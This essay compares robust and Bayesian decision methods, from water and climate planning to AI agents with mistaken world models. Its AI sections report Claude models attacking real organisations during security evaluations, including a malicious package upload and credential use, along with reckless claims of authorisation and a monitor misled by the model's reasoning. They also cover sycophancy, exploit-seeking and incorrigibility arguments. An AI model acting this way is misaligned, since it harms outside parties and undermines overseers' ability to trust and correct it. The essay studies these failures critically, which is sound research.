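Studies of water supply face the same difficulty. *Comparison of robust optimization and info-gap methods for water resource management* (Roach, Kapelan and colleagues, 2016) compares info-gap theory's local measure of robustness with one that covers all the futures considered. But the info-gap analysis selected from strategies that people had specified in advance, while the other method used an algorithm to generate its own. If the two recommend different reservoirs or pipelines, the reason could be the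 measure of robustness or the strategies each method considered.

*Selecting Portfolios of Water Supply and Demand Management Strategies Under Uncertainty* (Matrosov, Padula and Harou, 2013) compared economic optimisation with RDM on the Thames water system, which supplies London. Planners there must combine new sources of supply with measures that reduce demand. Ten measures that a company can either adopt or reject give 1,024 possible combinations, even before it decides when to build each one. The two methods can be used together, with an optimiser searching for the best plan under given assumptions and RDM then showing where that plan fails.

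### Why measures of robustness disagree

Analysts who compare the same plans across the same futures can still disagree about which plan is most robust. Bartholomew and Kwakkel, drawing on a 2018 survey by McPhail and colleagues, explain that measures of robustness differ in whether they are based on a plan's own results or on a comparison with the alternatives, how much weight they give to extreme futures, and how they combine results from different futures, for example by taking an average or measuring the spread.

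The three AI policies show how much this can matter:

| Measure | Release | Staged release | Long pause | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Worst value | 0 | 50 | 10 | Staged release |
| Largest regret | 70 | 20 | 60 | Staged release |
| Mean regret | 23.3 | 15 | 36.7 | Staged release |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 41.1 | 13.1 | 24.5 | Staged release |
| States worth at least 60 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Release |
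| Best value | 100 | 80 | 70 | Release |

The agreement of the first four measures is only partly reassuring. A policy worth 5 in every state would have no spread, so it would beat staged release on spread despite being far worse in every state. Analysts who use spread need to combine it with a measure of how good the results are.

Rennels and colleagues cite the survey by McPhail and colleagues and a 2015 study of water planning by Herman and colleagues as evidence that regret-based measures tend to rank policies in the same order. They expect that counting the futures in which a policy is good enough could change the rankings more. The table fits this pattern, since both regret measures favour staged release and the count favours release. A second regret measure is therefore a weak check on a result from the first.

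The methods can lead to very different climate policies. In *Climate policies under climate model uncertainty*, Van der Ploeg and Rezai took the temperature calculations from three well-known economic models and added a fourth that represents the view of climate sceptics. Maximin led to substantial caution and minimax regret to moderate caution. Max-max, which chooses the policy with the best possible outcome, led to no climate policy.

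The first two rules differ in how they treat the money that would be wasted on cutting emissions if the sceptics were right. Minimax regret counts this waste as a mistake and weighs it against the mistake of doing too little. Maximin gives it no weight, because a world in which emissions do no harm is never the worst case. So a planner who switches from expected value to "a robust method" has decided very little until they specify which one.

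Changing the model can affect the advice as much as changing the decision rule. Cai reports that adding five interacting tipping risks, including the loss of the Amazon rainforest and the Greenland ice sheet, raised the initial social cost of carbon nearly eightfold. (The social cost of carbon is the present value of the damage from one more unit of emissions.) That model assigns every risk a probability and uses no robust rule. Even a technical convenience, calculating in ten-year rather than one-year steps, raised the best carbon tax in DICE by up to about 50%.

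These results weaken the argument that planners need a robust rule to justify strong precautions, since a better account of the dangers can also justify them. But they also support the critics of expected value, because they show how much one best model can differ from the next.

### Defence plans

Defence planners have to buy weapons years before they know which war, if any, they will fight. In 2016 a RAND team applied RDM to the mix of munitions, testing plans against a wide range of conditions.

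Suppose, as an invented example, that a budget buys 100 loads of munitions, of two types. A land war would need 90 loads of type A and 10 of type B, and a naval war would need 30 of A and 70 of B. Planners think a land war has a probability of 0.8. If they minimise the expected shortage, they buy 90 loads of A and 10 of B, which meets the need in a land war but leaves them 60 loads short in a naval one. If they minimise the largest shortage, they buy 60 of A and 40 of B and are 30 loads short in either war.

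Much of the gap between the expected-value and minimax plans closes if large shortages do disproportionate harm. If harm grows with the square of the shortage, the plan with the lowest expected harm contains 78 loads of A and 22 of B. It falls 12 loads short in a land war and 48 in a naval war. An expected-value planner who measures harm carefully will therefore include some protection against the less likely war, though less than a minimax planner would.

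A stress test of a munitions plan can show where stocks would run out. To find out whether RDM leads to better purchases than maximising expected value, analysts would also have to draw up a plan with each method, using the same budget and possible wars, and compare the two.

### Whether planners decided better

Lempert describes the aim of RDM as better decisions rather than better predictions. The studies above test that claim only in computer models. They are also not fully independent, because Lempert co-wrote the 2007 lake study and both 2012 climate studies.

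Simulated tests can also favour one method. Bartholomew and Kwakkel tested the final plans in a large set of futures and scored them for robustness. That score favours methods that search for robustness from the start, just as scoring plans on their performance in one reference future favours methods that search in that future. Such a test is useful for measuring the size of the trade-off, but people still have to decide which score matters.

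Evidence about real users mostly concerns the decision-making process. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle that decision-makers repeat until they settle on a robust strategy, and credits RDM with starting "a new conversation" among them. Rennels and colleagues also suggest that policymakers may find their method easier to accept because it does not require choosing one model.

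These benefits are real when the alternative is deadlock. A water company and its regulator may do better by agreeing on a decent plan than by arguing for ten years about rainfall forecasts. But a process that ends when the participants are satisfied will leave many of them satisfied whether or not the plan is good, so their approval is weak evidence that they decided better.

Researchers could test this more directly by randomly assigning groups of planners to RDM, info-gap theory or expected value, giving them all the same simulated lake or water system, and running their plans through futures none had seen. They could agree in advance to report both average and worst results, so that the choice of score wouldn't decide the winner. Unlike the existing simulations, this would also show how people use the methods, including the mistakes they make.

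Water companies could also test the methods on their own records. One team could plan with RDM and another with optimisation, both using only what was known in 1990, and then compare their plans with the droughts and demand that followed. Each region has only one history, so the test would need many companies. It would still provide little evidence about disasters too rare to appear in a few decades of records.

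## AI agents whose model of the world is wrong

Unlike planners who choose a water system or a climate policy, an AI agent soon sees the results of most of its decisions. It can use this experience to correct a wrong model, and then maximise expected value safely, if the true model is among those it considers (realizability). If the true model is not among them, more evidence can make the agent more confident in a false model and its decisions worse.

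### The closest wrong model

Suppose an agent can take or decline a bet. If it bets, it gains 1 on a success and loses 1.5 on a failure. If it declines, it gets 0, so betting is worthwhile only if the success rate is above 0.6. The agent considers two models, with success rates of 0.2 and 0.7, and gives them equal credence. The true rate is 0.5. The agent sees the result of every trial, whether or not it bets.

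At first the agent declines, which is correct. The bet is worth −1 under the first model and 0.25 under the second, an average of −0.375. As the agent learns, each success multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 3.5 (0.7/0.2), and each failure multiplies them by 0.375 (0.3/0.8). When half the trials succeed, the odds grow by an average factor of about 1.146 per trial. After about ten trials they reach 4 to 1, and the agent starts betting because the bet begins to look profitable. After 100 trials they are about 800,000 to 1. The agent now expects to gain 0.25 from each bet but loses 0.25 on average, while refusing a safe option worth 0.

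The statistician Robert Berk proved a general version of this result in 1966. If none of the agent's models is true, then under fairly mild conditions a Bayesian's beliefs settle on the models closest to the truth in relative entropy, the same measure that Hansen and Sargent use in their penalty. With a true rate of 0.5, the relative entropy is 0.087 for the model with a rate of 0.7 and 0.223 for the model with a rate of 0.2. The odds in favor of the 0.7 model grow at a rate equal to the difference, 0.136.

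Relative entropy measures how well a model predicts and does not depend on payoffs. The 0.2 model predicts worse, but an agent that believed it would have declined the bet and lost nothing. With other payoffs, the error that led the agent to take the bet would be harmless. If the agent lost only 0.8 on a failure, the bet would be worth 0.1 at the true rate, and the agent would be right to take it, although its reason would still be wrong.

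### Errors that produce their own evidence

In that example, the agent's choices did not affect the results it saw. In many situations they do, and in 2016 the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced the Berk-Nash equilibrium to describe such cases. An agent's behaviour is in this equilibrium if it is the best choice under whichever of the agent's models best fits the data that the behaviour produces.

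Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this idea to sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users who are wrong. In their theory, an agent can agree with a mistaken user or correct them. Users approve of agreement with probability a and of correction with probability c. The agent cannot represent these as separate quantities. Its model has a single number, θ, and assumes that users approve of agreement with probability θ and of correction with probability 1 − θ. If the agent agrees a fraction s of the time, the value that best fits its experience is:

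θ = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − c)

The agent prefers to agree whenever θ is above 0.5.

Suppose users approve of agreement 60% of the time (a = 0.6) and of correction 80% of the time (c = 0.8), so correcting them is the better choice. An agent that always corrects users estimates θ as 0.2 and expects 80% approval for correction. An agent that always agrees estimates θ as 0.6 and infers that users would approve of correction only 40% of the time. Both agents therefore continue as before, and each sees exactly the approval rate it expects for the action it takes.

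If users tend to dislike both agreement and correction, the agent doesn't settle on either. For example, if users approve of agreement with probability a = 0.3 and of correction with probability c = 0.4, an agent that always agrees concludes that correction would win 70% approval and switches. Once it has always corrected users for long enough, it concludes that agreement would win 60% and switches back. Xu and colleagues show that honesty is the only behaviour that can persist when c is above 0.5 and a is below it. An agent that knew both probabilities would choose honesty whenever c was higher than a.

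That comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of misspecification, because the agent in the second case already knows the truth. An agent that could represent a and c separately, but always agreed, would get no evidence about correction and might never try it. If it instead corrects users 10% of the time, it will learn that correction works better. An agent with a single number that experiments at the same rate arrives at a θ of 0.56 and still prefers to agree.

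Xu and colleagues also model deception. An agent can report a security weakness for 10 points, or exploit it for 100 points if it isn't caught and −100 if it is. Exploiting has the higher expected score only if the probability of getting caught is below 0.45. The agent's estimate of that probability has to stay within a fixed range. If the range is 0 to 0.1 and the agent gets caught every time, its estimate rises to 0.1 and stops there. The agent still expects 80 points from exploiting, so it keeps doing it however often it is caught. If the range is 0.9 to 1, the agent never expects more than −80 points from exploiting, so it never tries it.

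### How closely language models fit the theory

Xu and colleagues tested both models on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. In the sycophancy experiment, they told each language model to maximise a user satisfaction score and showed it the last ten results. They tried 100 combinations of a and c, with ten runs of 50 steps for each.

The language models mostly corrected users when only correction usually earned a reward, and mostly agreed when only agreement did. When both usually earned a reward, the runs varied widely. The models switched between correcting and agreeing most often when neither usually earned one. These results fit the theory, but an agent with no model of users would behave in much the same way if it repeated whatever had just earned a reward and switched after a failure. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think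 that the language models held the mistaken belief that the theory describes.

Xu and colleagues justify treating AI agents as Bayesian learners by citing research which suggests that language models learn from examples in a prompt in a roughly Bayesian way. Even if that is right, ten results are too few to produce the near-certainty that Berk's theorem describes. In the betting example, ten trials bring the odds only to about 4 to 1.

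In the deception experiment, the researchers wrote the agents' beliefs into the prompts, so the results mostly show that language models follow instructions. They told the "overconfident" agent that its risk of getting caught was below 10% and that it rarely updated this belief, "even after failures". It went on exploiting almost every time, even when it was certain to get caught. They told the "pessimistic" agent to expect a risk above 90%, and it almost never exploited, even when there was no risk.

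Under a third prompt, agents had to estimate the risk from their own results, but keep the estimate between 0.1 and 0.6. These agents exploited less as the risk rose, but often did not stop completely once it passed 0.45. Their short memory may explain part of this, since an agent that stops exploiting soon forgets its past failures.

Xu and colleagues recommend building AI systems that cannot form beliefs optimistic enough to justify unsafe actions. This works in their game, but the designer has to know the payoffs. If a successful exploit earned 2,000 points instead of 100, it would be worth trying at any risk below about 0.95. An agent whose lowest possible estimate of the risk was 0.9 could then start exploiting again.

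### Mistaking the internet for a simulation

A series of incidents in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether an agent acted on a false belief. Anthropic was testing its Claude models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which an AI system breaks into a fictional target to find hidden information. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a configuration error let the models reach the real internet. Four Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Mythos 5 then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

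Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed the first three incidents mainly to operational failure and the agents' false beliefs about their surroundings. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, revised that diagnosis to biased reasoning, which favoured conclusions that let the task continue, and recklessness, a willingness to pursue the task even when this could cause harm.

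To tell these apart, the researchers edited the records of the incidents and reran the models from chosen points. If a false belief alone had caused an attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it.

| Model | What it usually wrote about its target | Effect of added signs that the target was real | What reliably stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Almost none on its actions | A plain statement that the host was live and public |
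| Internal research model | Part of a sealed replica of the internet | Not tested in the same way | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | None | A note prohibiting access |

The internal research model's actions depended most clearly on its stated belief. When the researchers reran it from the point where it had originally recognised a real company, it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of runs. It always stopped when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the environment was real, and never stopped when they inserted one that the environment was simulated.

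Opus 4.7 usually recognised that the company was real but wrongly believed it had permission to attack. When asked during the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When the researchers asked who had granted that authorisation, it always conceded that it had none. Yet it raised the question unprompted in only 1.5% of repeat runs. Despite its false belief, it was reckless to attack a company it thought was real without checking that it had permission.

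Recklessness explains much more of what Mythos 5 did. When the researchers added evidence of realism just before it committed to uploading the package, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without that evidence. When the researchers stated outright that the host was live, it abandoned the original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

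Even Mythos 5's own estimate did not justify the upload. Asked at one point for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5%. If succeeding in a simulation has value 1 and attacking a real target has value −H, the expected value of going ahead is 0.95 − 0.05H. This is negative when H is above 19, and spreading malicious software seems more than 19 times as bad as passing an exercise is good. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding despite the 5% chance, Mythos 5 lowered its estimate to 1–2%.

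Berk's theorem does not explain this failure, because the true hypothesis, that the systems were real, was available to Mythos 5. Early on, it wrote that the registration page "smells like the REAL internet", but then argued itself out of that view. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of output on its own, judged 79% of the output to come from real systems, while Mythos 5 interpreted only about 1% that way during the incident.

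A Bayesian could reply that an elaborate enough simulation would produce the same output, so the output should not change anyone's mind. The answer then depends on which explanation was more probable beforehand, and a configuration error is surely more common than a complete replica of the internet.

Anthropic suggests that Claude models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are uncertain, because many of their training environments are simulations and the assumption was usually correct there. The researchers did not find a single root cause. However, an alternative version of Mythos 5 scored lower for biased reasoning after training on more alignment exercises, including impossible tasks that rewarded giving up. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the later models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%.

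### What a Bayesian can repair

The most direct remedy for misspecification is to consider more models. If the betting agent starts with equal credence in every success rate from 0 to 1, then after 50 successes in 100 trials it expects a rate of 0.5 and declines. It gives only about a 2% chance that the rate is above the 60% it would need. But a wider set of models takes more data and computing power to sort through, and it can still leave something out, such as a success rate that changes over time. (Infra-Bayesianism starts from the assumption that an agent's models will always be incomplete.)

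Even with the right models, a wrong prior can do harm when the agent has to act on little evidence. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) simulates a rational Bayesian who receives a forecast from a prediction program and then chooses a treatment. A doctor who hears that a patient will probably live two months needs to know how the patients in the program's data were treated. If they received little treatment, a stronger one may help, but if they received the strongest available, the doctor may only be able to offer comfort. Nyberg and colleagues find that a single mistaken prior belief can make decisions worse with the forecast than without it.

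Another remedy is to learn more slowly. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed in 2017 that ordinary Bayesian updating can perform badly when a statistical model is misspecified, and proposed tempering it. A tempered Bayesian raises the probability of the data under each model to a power η below 1, which reduces the weight of every observation:

new credence ∝ old credence × (probability of the data under the model)^η

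With η at 0.25, the odds in the betting example are about 30 to 1 after 100 trials instead of 800,000 to 1, and the agent starts betting after about 40 trials instead of ten. Tempering protects against premature confidence, but here it only delays the mistake, because 0.7 is still closer to the true rate than 0.2 is. An agent that scored each model by the payoff from acting on it would soon prefer the 0.2 model and decline the bet.

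Model checking addresses the error itself. Bayes' rule compares the models on the list with one another but doesn't test whether any of them fits the data. A statistician would also check how surprising the data are under the best model. If the success rate were really 0.7, the probability of 50 or fewer successes in 100 trials would be about one in 45,000. An agent that ran this test would have good reason to distrust both models and stop betting, even though the odds overwhelmingly favored one over the other.

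Whoever checks an agent's work should look at the data rather than the agent's account of it. One of the monitoring programs that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 incident flagged about 1% of actions when it could read the reasoning in which the model described everything as a simulation. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed.

### Deferring to people

An agent that distrusts its model could ask a person. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues argued in *The Off-Switch Game* that maximising expected value can itself give an agent a reason to do so. An agent that wants to satisfy a person's preferences, but is unsure what they are, can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person switch it off. If U is the value of the action to the person, then:

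- acting is worth the average of U
- deferring is worth the average of U or 0, whichever is higher in each case

Suppose the agent thinks the action is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 7 − 6 = 1. If the person always blocks the action when it would be harmful and allows it otherwise, deferring is worth 7. The agent gains 6 points from the person's knowledge. The strategist could gain in the same way from a study of alignment before choosing a policy.

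The argument weakens if people make mistakes or the agent is overconfident. With these numbers, deferring is better as long as the person is wrong less than 46% of the time. If the agent is 99% sure that the action is worth 10, deferring is better only if the person is wrong less than 2% of the time.

Misspecification can remove an agent's incentive to defer altogether. Suppose the agent estimates that an action is equally likely to be worth 4 or 8 to the person, but it is really worth −20 because of a harm that the agent's model leaves out. The agent is uncertain about the person's preferences, but every possibility it considers favours acting, so it expects to gain nothing from deferring and will treat an attempt to switch it off as a mistake. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) gives examples in which programming errors in the set of possible preferences remove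 an agent's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey argued for systems that obey such commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified component works.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, extend the original argument to agents that learn preferences from people's choices. They prove that if people are fallible, an agent will remain under their supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what they want, rather than relying on a single best prediction. They also note that developers usually make people choose between two answers, even when people consider the answers incomparable. People may then choose differently on different occasions, which makes them look less rational to the agent and weakens its reason to defer to them. The remedy is to let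 people say that they cannot rank the answers.

An agent also needs a working way to defer. Anthropic researchers gave the internal research model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, and it used the command in every repeat run that started from the point where its original target had shut down. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but another configuration error prevented this, and it went on to attack outside systems.

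Benavoli and colleagues propose giving obedience to shutdown commands strict priority. An agent would compare two actions by how well they complete its task only if they obeyed the command equally well. No reward for finishing the task, however large, could then justify evading shutdown. But strict priority breaks Savage's rule that no outcome may be so bad that even the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else. Letting people call options incomparable also breaks his requirement that they rank every pair. Taken literally, strict priority also means an agent would give up any amount of useful work to reduce even slightly its chance of missing a shutdown command.

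## AI agents that plan for the worst case

Some researchers try to protect agents from wrong models by having them keep a set of models instead of settling on one. The agent chooses the action whose worst expected result across the set is best. This applies maxmin expected utility to a program that makes repeated decisions.

In the betting example, a bet is worth 2.5p − 1.5 at success rate p, and declining is worth 0. The Bayesian agent came to believe the rate was 0.7 when it was actually 0.5. An agent that treats every rate from 0.2 to 0.7 as possible declines the bet, because it judges the bet by the lowest rate, where the bet is worth −1. Declining saves 0.25 per trial if the true rate is 0.5, but if the true rate is 0.7, the agent forgoes 0.25 per trial for as long as it keeps the whole range.

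The agent can narrow the range as it learns. Suppose it uses a 95% confidence interval around the observed success rate, and 70% of trials succeed. After about 80 trials, the lower end of the interval rises above 0.6 and the agent starts betting. By then it has forgone about 20 points. If half the trials succeed, the interval narrows around 0.5 and the agent keeps declining. This method works only if the success rate stays constant.

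### The robust Bellman equation

Most agents make chains of decisions, in which each action affects what they can do next. Engineers describe such a chain as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some situation, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new situation, with probabilities that depend only on the current situation and the action. (Textbooks call the situation a "state", but it is not a complete way the world might be.)

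The Bellman equation finds the best agent's policy by working backwards. The value of a situation is the reward for the best action plus the average value of the situation that follows. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, worried that the resulting plans are very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which usually come from limited data. They replaced the single probability distribution for each situation s and action a with a set P(s, a):

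V(s) = highest, over actions a, of {lowest, over p in P(s, a), of E_p[r + λV(s′)]}

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and λ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards.

For example, a delivery robot might have to choose between two corridors at a fork. The short one leads to a delivery worth 10, but if the robot slips there, it falls down some steps, an outcome worth −20. The long one is safe and worth 7. If the probability of slipping is q, the short corridor has an expected value of 10 − 30q. The robot's best estimate of q is 5%, which makes the short corridor worth 8.5, but its data are consistent with anything from 2% to 20%. In the worst case, 20%, the short corridor is worth 4, so a robust robot takes the long one and values the fork at 7.

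One step earlier, the robot chooses between staying to recharge, which is worth 5, and taking a lift to the fork. The fork is worth 7 in the worst case, the lift works with a probability between 0.8 and 0.95, and a breakdown is worth 0. Ignoring the discount, taking the lift is worth at least 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, so the robot takes it. Because the robot can use the value of the fork, it doesn't have to compare every complete plan in every possible building.

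### Why the sets are rectangular

This shortcut works because the robot's set is rectangular, so the worst case for the lift doesn't limit the worst case for the corridor. Grand-Clément (2026) shows in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that for general sets, merely calculating the worst-case result of an agent's fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means nobody expects a fast method for every case. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls such problems "very unwieldy" because the usual step-by-step methods no longer work.

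With a rectangular set, an agent may guard against impossible worlds. Suppose there is oil in only one of two corridors, and the robot loses 6 points for each oily corridor it crosses. It can lose at most 6 points, but a rectangular set allows oil in both corridors, so the robot plans for a loss of 12. Iyengar notes the same problem with Ellsberg's urn.

Planning for the worst case can also keep an agent from benefiting from what it learns. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, an agent repeatedly chooses between two doors. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the agent does not know which. With λ at 0.9, choosing at random every time has an expected value of 2.37. An agent that chooses at random once and then remembers which door led to the reward can expect 4.29, out of a possible 4.74. But the standard robust method allows an imaginary opponent to swap the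 doors before every visit, which makes memory useless, so the agent can guarantee only 2.37.

Iyengar accepts that this opponent is the wrong model when the probabilities are fixed but unknown. He suggests it may suit a road network, where traffic can change before a driver returns to the same junction, but not a fast data network, where delays may change more slowly than data move. In a stable environment, a robust agent should therefore re-estimate its sets as it gathers data, as the betting agent did, instead of planning once for an opponent who can change the probabilities at any moment.

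### How wide to make the set

The robot chooses the short corridor as long as the highest slipping probability in its set is below 10%, so designers set the robot's caution by choosing the size of the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, an earlier paper with the same title as Grand-Clément's notes, uses past observations to build a set that has a chosen chance, such as 95%, of containing the true probabilities. The agent then has at least that chance of getting at least its guaranteed value.

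Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* that widening the set can never raise the guaranteed value. They also warn that a set that is too small makes decisions look safer than they are. A high guaranteed value may therefore result from a good plan or just from a small set.

Iyengar measured this trade-off on randomly generated problems in which an agent has to decide when to stop a changing process and collect a reward. With 95% confidence sets, the robust plan earned about 15% less than the ordinary plan when the estimated probabilities were exactly right, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times as high. Iyengar attributed this to the two plans differing in only a few critical situations, so that the robust plan gave up reward for protection only where protection mattered. He called these experiments preliminary,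 and they used at most 200 situations.

The extra computing time is modest for problems of this size. Nilim and El Ghaoui describe it as practically nothing, and in Iyengar's tests with 500 situations the robust calculation took 9 seconds instead of 5. With 2,000 situations it took 650 seconds instead of 136, although he had not optimised the code. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) speeds up the calculation by breaking each step into a few simpler problems. But these methods calculate a separate value for every situation. An agent that writes software or answers email meets far more situations than any table could list, so its designers would have to approximate the values, and the guarantees may then no longer hold.

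### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of agents that learn even though none of their models describes the world completely. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), presented it as a solution to the failure of Bayesian methods when the truth is missing from the prior. (Diffractor is the pen name of Alexander Appel.)

An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can leave some of these probabilities unspecified. For example, the hypothesis that the success rate is always between 0.2 and 0.7 can be true even if the rate changes from trial to trial in a pattern too complicated for the agent to represent.

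The agent evaluates a plan by its lower expectation, the lowest expected value under any distribution in the set. It can average over hypotheses when it has reasonable weights for them. Otherwise, it puts the distributions into one set and evaluates the plan under the worst of them.

The new element is the way the agent learns. After an observation, a Bayesian discards everything that did not happen and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Doing this to each distribution in a set can make an agent abandon its plan halfway, as happened with Ellsberg's urn. An infra-Bayesian agent prevents this by keeping a record of what it would have received in the cases it has ruled out. Each member of its set is an affine measure, a pair (λμ, b), which gives a plan with payoff f the value:

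λE_μ[f] + b

Here μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor (not the discount used earlier), and b is a fixed amount. When the agent rules out some cases, it removes them from μ without rescaling the rest, and adds their expected payoff to b. It then rescales the whole set at once, which does not change the ranking of plans.

Suppose the agent faces the same urn, with 40 black balls and 80 red or yellow ones. It holds the 10-euro ticket on yellow and plans to bet on red, then hears that the ball is not yellow. For three of the possible urns, the values after the update are:

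| Yellow balls in the urn | b, from the ticket | Value with a bet on red | Value with a bet on black |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| 40 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 80 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 10 |

The lowest value is 6.67 for red and 3.33 for black, so the agent keeps to its plan. It also has no reason to pay to avoid the announcement.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objection to a similar proposal also applies here. Without the ticket, b would be zero in every row and the agent would bet on black. For an AI agent, this dependence on the ticket may be an acceptable drawback, because designers can check a plan in advance and rely on the agent to follow it.

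### What the agent can learn

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves that agents can learn with hypotheses of this kind. In each round, the agent chooses an action and sees the result, and it knows how much reward every result brings. Each of its models assigns a set of probability distributions to every action. The result can follow any distribution in the set, and which one it follows can depend on the agent's past behaviour.

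The theory still assumes that at least one model is true, but a model counts as true if the environment stays within its sets. This assumption is much easier to satisfy than ordinary realizability. In one of Appel and Kosoy's examples, a household robot has fairly exact probabilities for how objects move but only broad sets for what people will do.

Regret here is the gap between what the agent earns and the value it could have guaranteed if it had known the true model from the start. This is a lower standard than the best result available in hindsight, which earlier research showed can be impractically slow to learn. For two kinds of problem, total regret provably grows no faster than about the square root of the number of rounds. With a hundred times as many rounds, the upper limit on total regret is about ten times as high, so the limit on average regret per round falls to about a tenth.

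Several models can be true at once, which limits excessive caution. If the betting agent's success rate always stays between 0.65 and 0.7, the models "0.2 to 0.7" and "0.65 to 0.7" are both true. Under the first model, the agent can guarantee only 0, by declining, but under the second it can guarantee 0.125 per bet. An agent with low regret against both models must eventually do about as well as the better guarantee, so it has to learn to bet.

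The bounds are weaker in practice than they seem. One covers tasks that the agent repeats from the start many times, with S situations, A actions and H steps in each attempt. For T attempts, this bound grows as H√(S³AT), while the best earlier bound grew as H² times the cube root of SAT². Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A/H⁶. With 100 situations, ten actions and ten steps, that means more than a billion attempts. Appel and Kosoy do not provide a fast algorithm, and they leave open whether one with a comparable bound exists.

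### The first infra-Bayesian agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working version. It handles only problems in which the agent faces the same choice every round and its actions do not change its situation.

In one test, the agent chooses between two arms of a slot machine. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change every round for unknown reasons. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees a payout probability of at least 0.4. Its regret is at most 0.3 per round, while an agent that always pulls the first arm can have a regret of 0.5. But each Bayesian agent in the test was certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues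 acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that gave every pair equal weight would also pull the second arm.

A second test includes a trap. One arm pays 1 with a probability of 0.7 and the other with a probability of 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In "risky" worlds the better arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent puts no probability on being in a risky world, but otherwise reasons like a Bayesian. The table shows the results for agents that always choose the action they currently rate highest:

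| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th-percentile regret |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with a correct prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe. If those were the settings, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm in 99 of 100 rounds and never became less cautious.

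On the same reading, pulling the better arm gains 0.4 in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one. A Bayesian who knew which arm was better would avoid it if the probability of a risky world was above 4%. Ignoring probabilities helps only if the designers would otherwise have chosen a prior below 4% when the true probability was above it. Designers could plausibly make that mistake, but a Bayesian could also guard against it by raising the prior.

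Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already guessed the agent's choice. A transparent box contains 1 dollar. An opaque box contains 10 dollars if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Taking only the opaque box is better on average if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent chose correctly at every level of accuracy. An agent that follows causal decision theory always takes both boxes, because its choice cannot change what is already in them.

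This result provides little evidence in favor of planning for the worst case. The researchers gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the prediction depends on the agent's policy, so it had nothing to learn and no uncertainty about the model. Any agent that calculated the expected value of its whole policy from this information would have made the same choice.

The experiments do not show whether the method can handle several steps, many hypotheses or the neural networks that modern agents use. In the implemented version, total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average regret per round does not shrink.

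### Agents that ask a mentor

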